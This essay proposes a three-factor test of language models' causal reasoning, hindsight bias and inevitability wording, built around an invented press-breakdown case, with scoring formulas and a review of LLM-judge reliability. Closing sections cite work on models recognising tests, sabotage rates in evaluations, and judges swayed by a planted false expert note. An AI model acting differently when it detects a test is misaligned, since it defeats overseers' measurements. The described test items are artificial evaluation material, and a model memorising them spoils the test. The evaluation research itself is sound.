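Most studies of language models test either their causal judgment or their hindsight, and few examine the explanations that users read. A single test could cover all three. Nobody has run the design proposed below, though most of its parts come from earlier experiments. It independently varies whether the evidence supports a supposed cause, whether the story about that cause is plausible, and what the model learns about the outcome.

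The first two factors come from research on human reasoning. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave people short arguments that varied in validity and in how believable their conclusions were. Both affected people's judgments, and believability had more influence when the argument was invalid. The third factor comes from Fischhoff's experiments, in which different students read different endings to the same war.

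### One case in eighteen versions

Every version of this invented case begins with the same facts. A company runs several hundred identical presses. Press 14 is older than most, has whined faintly since January and will work extra shifts in March. It also passed an inspection in February, has a new bearing and has the company's most experienced operator. On 28 February, engineers made one change to it. In half the versions they switched it to a thinner oil, a plausible cause of a breakdown, and in the other half they repainted it from grey to green, an implausible one.

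The model then reads one of these six reports about 400 other presses:

| Evidence | Thinner oil (plausible) | Green paint (implausible) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the cause | In January, engineers drew lots to choose 200 presses for the thinner oil. Within a month, 80 of them broke down, compared with 8 of the 200 that kept the old oil. | In January, engineers drew lots to choose 200 presses to paint green. Within a month, 80 of them broke down, compared with 8 of the 200 that stayed grey. |
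| Does not support it | The same, but 80 of the 200 that kept the old oil broke down. | The same, but 80 of the 200 that stayed grey broke down. |
| Leaves it undetermined | In January, engineers switched all 400 presses to the thinner oil. Within a month, 160 broke down. Nobody kept earlier records. | In January, engineers painted all 400 presses green. Within a month, 160 broke down. Nobody kept earlier records. |

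Each report has three possible endings, which makes 18 versions:

- Disclosed: "Press 14 broke down on 19 March."
- Reversed: "Press 14 ran through March without a breakdown."
- Withheld: the text stops on 1 March.

In the supported version, the changed presses broke down ten times as often as the unchanged ones. The formula for the probability of necessity implies that at least 90% of the changed presses' breakdowns would not have happened without the change, so the change probably caused Press 14's breakdown. In the unsupported version, changed and unchanged presses broke down equally often, so the trial provides no evidence that the change caused the breakdown. In the undetermined version, nobody knows how often unchanged presses break down.

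The changed presses broke down 40% of the time in every version, so the chance of a breakdown beforehand is the same whichever report the model reads. The facts about Press 14 point both ways, because a model given only the 40% figure could repeat it in every version. Jhang's short hindsight items also left little to reinterpret.

Reversing the ending tests whether a model will explain any result with a plausible story. Thin oil could protect a bearing poorly, but it could also circulate faster and keep the bearing cool. If the trial found that the oil had no effect, a model that blames the oil for a breakdown and credits it for a month without one is not using the evidence.

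People who have not seen the evidence should rate how plausible each cause is, since the tester's own opinion is not enough. The tester should keep only the pairs with clearly different ratings. The implausible cause must still be possible, or a careful reader might dismiss the trial as a fraud. For example, green paint could conceivably block a vent. Each cause appears with each kind of evidence, so a model can't succeed by knowing what usually breaks machines. ACED's random causal roles likewise prevent an agent from relying on such knowledge.

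### What to ask

The model first answers an open question: "Why did Press 14 break down in March?" The question doesn't name a cause, since naming one would tell the model what to check. Two estimates follow:

- Judging only by what people knew on 1 March, how likely was a breakdown that month?
- How likely would a breakdown have been if the press had kept its old oil?

The questions are about the smooth month when the ending is reversed. When the ending is withheld, the model describes the press's prospects and then estimates both outcomes. This version omits the ending instead of telling the model to ignore it, because a model told to ignore information does not behave like one that never had it.

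The estimate without the cause can reveal a contradiction between a model's explanation and its numbers. For example, a model might blame the oil but put the chance of a breakdown at 40% with either oil.

Writing an explanation might itself make the outcome seem more likely, as causal model theory predicts for people. To isolate the effect of the ending, the tester should also ask for the first estimate in a fresh conversation, using the same wording each time and without asking for an explanation. Comparing the two estimates would show whether explaining adds to the bias.

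### Scoring the causal claims

A coder records whether each explanation names the change as the cause or probable cause of the breakdown. The table gives invented results for two models.

| Evidence and story | Model A names the change | Model B names the change |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, plausible | 95% | 75% |
| Supported, implausible | 75% | 75% |
| Unsupported, plausible | 60% | 25% |
| Unsupported, implausible | 10% | 25% |

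For Model A, the average effect of evidence is the increase in endorsement when the evidence supports the cause:

½ × [(95 − 60) + (75 − 10)] = 50 points

The average effect of the story is the increase when the cause is plausible:

½ × [(95 − 75) + (60 − 10)] = 35 points

Model A answers 95%, 75%, 40% and 90% of items correctly in the four versions, so its overall accuracy is 75%. That average does not show that the model endorses 60% of unsupported claims that have a plausible story. Model B has the same accuracy and the same 50-point effect of evidence, but its effect of story is zero, and its mistakes are unrelated to plausibility.

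The scores are equal because, when each version is equally common, the effect of story cancels out and accuracy is 50% plus half the effect of evidence. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model prefers plausible stories. For Model A, the effect of story is 20 points when the evidence supports the cause and 50 when it does not. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in people.

Subtracting accuracy on the versions where story and evidence conflict from accuracy on those where they agree gives the same result. For Model A, that is 92.5% − 57.5%, or 35 points. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports this difference for 14 models on logic problems. The average was 10.8 points. The difference was positive for 12 models, and among those it ranged from 0.8 points for gpt-oss-20b to 46.9 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.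 Those problems contain no causal evidence, so the results don't show what the difference would be on this test.

A story's plausibility should affect a model's judgment when the evidence is weak. This case uses a large randomized trial so that plausibility should hardly matter. A second set of cases with small trials could test whether models give plausibility more weight when they should.

The undetermined versions need their own score. An answer of "we can't tell" earns credit only if it also names the missing evidence, which here is the breakdown rate without the change. The tester should also report how often the model withholds judgment in the other versions. A model that answers "we can't tell" in 90% of the undetermined versions and 85% of the supported ones is mostly withholding judgment regardless of the evidence.

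Combining these rates into one score can hide them. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) counted a judgment as uncertain when a model's probabilities for and against a causal link conflicted or nearly matched. Raising the penalty for uncertainty from zero to its maximum lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's table and text are also inconsistent about which penalties favour caution.

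### Scoring hindsight and inevitability

The hindsight score is the one that Jhang used. Suppose a model that has not seen the ending gives a breakdown 42% and a smooth month 57%. Other copies of the model, which have read an ending and must judge from what people knew on 1 March, give the breakdown 55% and the smooth month 66%. The score is

½ × [(55 − 42) + (66 − 57)] = 11 points

Using both endings helps prevent a false positive. If reading any ending led a model to give higher odds of machine trouble, its estimate for the breakdown would rise, its estimate for the smooth month would fall, and the two shifts would roughly cancel.

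The explanations need a separate score for how inevitable they make the outcome sound. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, provide a starting point. Their guide for coding news articles defines hindsight wording as presenting an outcome as obvious beforehand and understating the uncertainty that existed. It does not count an account that admits experts were divided and then notes which side proved right. It also separates hindsight from unsupported causal claims, which it treats as another category. The following scale adapts their definition:

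| Score | How the explanation treats the odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Says that the outcome was uncertain | "Most presses with this oil got through the month, so a breakdown was far from certain." |
| 1 | Gives causes without suggesting how likely the outcome was | "The thinner oil probably damaged the bearing." |
| 2 | Presents the outcome as foreseeable | "The whine was a clear sign of what was coming." |
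| 3 | Says that the outcome was bound to happen | "Once they changed the oil, a breakdown was only a matter of time." |

The last example scores 3 even if its claim about the oil is right, because the scale does not measure causal accuracy. A word search can't replace a coder, because "this was not inevitable" contains "inevitable" but should score 0.

An explanation can also make an outcome seem inevitable by leaving facts out. An answer to "why did it break down?" will naturally focus on the whine and the extra shifts, so it would be unfair to count the facts it mentions. The tester can instead ask for a short history of Press 14 up to 1 March, much as von der Beck asked people to write articles about the dam. The case contains three facts that suggest trouble and three that do not. Suppose histories written without the ending mention 2.5 of each kind on average, while those written after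 the model is told of a breakdown mention 2.8 of the facts that suggest trouble and 1.4 of the others. Being told the ending has then affected which facts the model includes.

Coders will disagree about some of this wording. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fettach and De Bie's two trained annotators reached 0.63 on whether an article contained hindsight wording, the highest of the nine categories. They agreed much less on which passages contained it, with an F1 of 0.33, the lowest of the nine. Coders should therefore score whole explanations instead of marking phrases.

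### Choosing cases and wording requests

The test should use invented cases so that a model can't recall the outcomes from its training data. It should also include some real events from after that data ends, because invented machines may behave too neatly. The tester should write new cases for each round and keep them private, since published items can enter later training data. Half of the claims with a definite answer should be valid, and the tester should score valid and invalid claims separately, so that a model can't do well by doubting every claim.

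Each case should include both academic and practical requests, a contrast taken from *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. An academic request might be "Assess what the records show about why Press 14 broke down." A practical one might be "I have to tell the plant manager why Press 14 broke down. What should I say?" Both must include the full report, so that only the purpose differs.

Testing two wordings of each request would show whether a result depends on a particular phrase. Repeating each wording would also help, because a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. Fettach and De Bie averaged several runs for this reason.

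A human comparison group would show what counts as a large effect. Each person should see only one version of a case, because people who judge both endings tend to notice that the ending should not matter. People could also choose which evidence to see, as they did in two of the four experiments in *Differences in the weighting and choice of evidence*, a study of how people learn about plausible and implausible causes. If careful readers reject the answer marked as correct, the case probably needs rewriting.

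### How many cases

Running the same case ten times does not produce ten independent results. If a model misreads the oil trial once, it will probably misread it again. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula for judges that share errors, and it applies equally to repeated answers. If *n* answers to a case have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

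*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and gives the 95% margin of error for a false endorsement rate of 60% in one version.

| Plan | Answers | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, 10 runs each | 400 | 73 | 11 points |
| 100 cases, 4 runs each | 400 | 160 | 8 points |
| 400 cases, 1 run each | 400 | 400 | 5 points |

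More cases are better than more runs. A reasonable compromise is 100 cases with four runs, one for each of the four wordings (two academic and two practical). That is enough to easily detect a 35-point effect of story, but not to rank two models that differ by 5 points. With 18 versions of each case, each model would write 7,200 answers to the open question.

Ignoring the correlation can change a conclusion. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better when they treated every judge's vote as a separate observation, but not when they counted each item once.

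The tester should also decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to matter. Jhang did this for 45 planned tests. Eleven confirmed the predicted direction, but only one of those effects exceeded the minimum Jhang had set.

### Who marks the answers

People can't read 7,200 explanations for every model, so a tester will probably use another language model as a judge. The judge should only decide whether each explanation attributes the breakdown to the oil. A program can then check whether that claim is right for the version the tested model read. If the judge had to decide whether the explanation was correct, it would have to weigh the same evidence and story as the tested model, and could make the same mistake.

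Good evidence shows that judges share mistakes with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers that match their own, which inflates the scores of less accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like themselves. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy.

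A panel of judges only partly solves this. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that the five best judges agreed more with one another (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28).

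Repeating a judgment reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges at temperature 0 changed their verdicts on from 0.13% to 5–10% of items, depending on the model, and on about 40% of close calls. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. But a judge that consistently mistakes "the oil may have contributed" for blame will do so in most of those 11 runs.

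Judges are also easily influenced by information they should ignore. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools to check whether an agent had completed a task, along with a false note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. The two Claude judges usually investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of earlier scores in the case it tested.

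A judge's stated reasons may not reveal what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one piece of creative writing as new and another as old, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's preferences by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. The tester should therefore hide the model's name, the type of evidence and any earlier scores from the judge.

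Scoring inevitability is probably the hardest part to automate. When six recent models looked for hindsight wording in Fettach and De Bie's 50 articles, they reported it in an average of 7.5, even with ten worked examples, compared with 11 in the reference coding. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in only 1.7. The models had one-line definitions while the annotators had the full guide, so a detailed scale might improve the models' performance. Until someone shows that it does, human raters should score a large share of these explanations.

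Model judges do better in some other annotation tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models and human annotators agreed with each other at rates similar to those within each group. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Disagreement between models can therefore show which explanations most need a human reader. People should also check a random sample of the other explanations, because the models may all make the same mistake.

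That sample should cover every version and every model. Okumura checked the judge only on one model's practical answers, which couldn't show whether it was equally reliable on other answers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used eight models to compare the wording of causal claims in research papers with the strength of the methods behind them. It treats agreement among the models as a check on consistency and human decisions on about 25 claims as a partial check on validity.

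With enough human codes, the tester can correct the results for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge detects 90% of real endorsements and wrongly reports endorsement in 5% of the other explanations. If it reports endorsement in 60% of cases, the true rate is about (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 65%. The correction needs separate error rates for each model, and ideally for each version, since a judge may misread plausible stories more often than implausible ones.

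### When nobody knows the real cause

A tester can decide whether a report supports a causal claim without knowing the true cause. This matters because real events rarely have a known cause, and success with invented presses may be weak evidence of how a model handles bankruptcies or elections. For example, the tester can take the report of a real randomized trial and remove the control group. The shortened report no longer shows how well the treatment works, and the tester can see that without knowing the true effect.

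Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, used planted flaws in a similar way. They put one flaw at a time into an invented policy study by deleting evidence or rewriting a section. Their model-based auditor found 8 of the 11 flaws, compared with 2 for a keyword search. In an early version of the test, the detector found every flaw because the planted sentences contained the phrases it looked for. Adding "there was no control group" to a case would make it too easy in the same way.

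A planted flaw removes some of a report's support, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The auditor was also too severe on real research. It rated the risk higher than two human annotators had in 25 of the 33 assessments it completed on five economics papers. Testers need intact reports as well as damaged ones to detect such excessive doubt.

Hindsight is easier to test on real events, because the score compares a model's estimates with and without the outcome and doesn't depend on what caused the event. A tester could collect news reports written before an election held after the model's training data ended, and show the result to only some copies of the model. Showing a reversed result would be harder, since later reports might make it obvious that the result was false.

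### When a model recognizes the test

Models may also answer more carefully when they suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. These figures measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, but a model may not consider the question unprompted.

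A test can still be unreliable if the model recognises it as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Artificial settings can also make behaviour look worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study in which more realistic settings, with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

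The three-factor design partly protects against distortion from a model suspecting that it is being tested, because it compares versions that should look equally like a test. If suspicion lowered endorsement by 10 points in every version, the effects of evidence and story would stay the same. But suspicion might instead make a model check the evidence more carefully, which would make the effect of story look smaller than it is in ordinary use.

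Practical requests and many settings besides factories should help. A tester could also replay a real conversation about work and add the question about the press at the end, a method that *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes for other tests. Separate copies of the model could then rate how much each conversation looks like a test. If the effect of story is larger in the conversations that look most natural, the test's overall average probably understates it.
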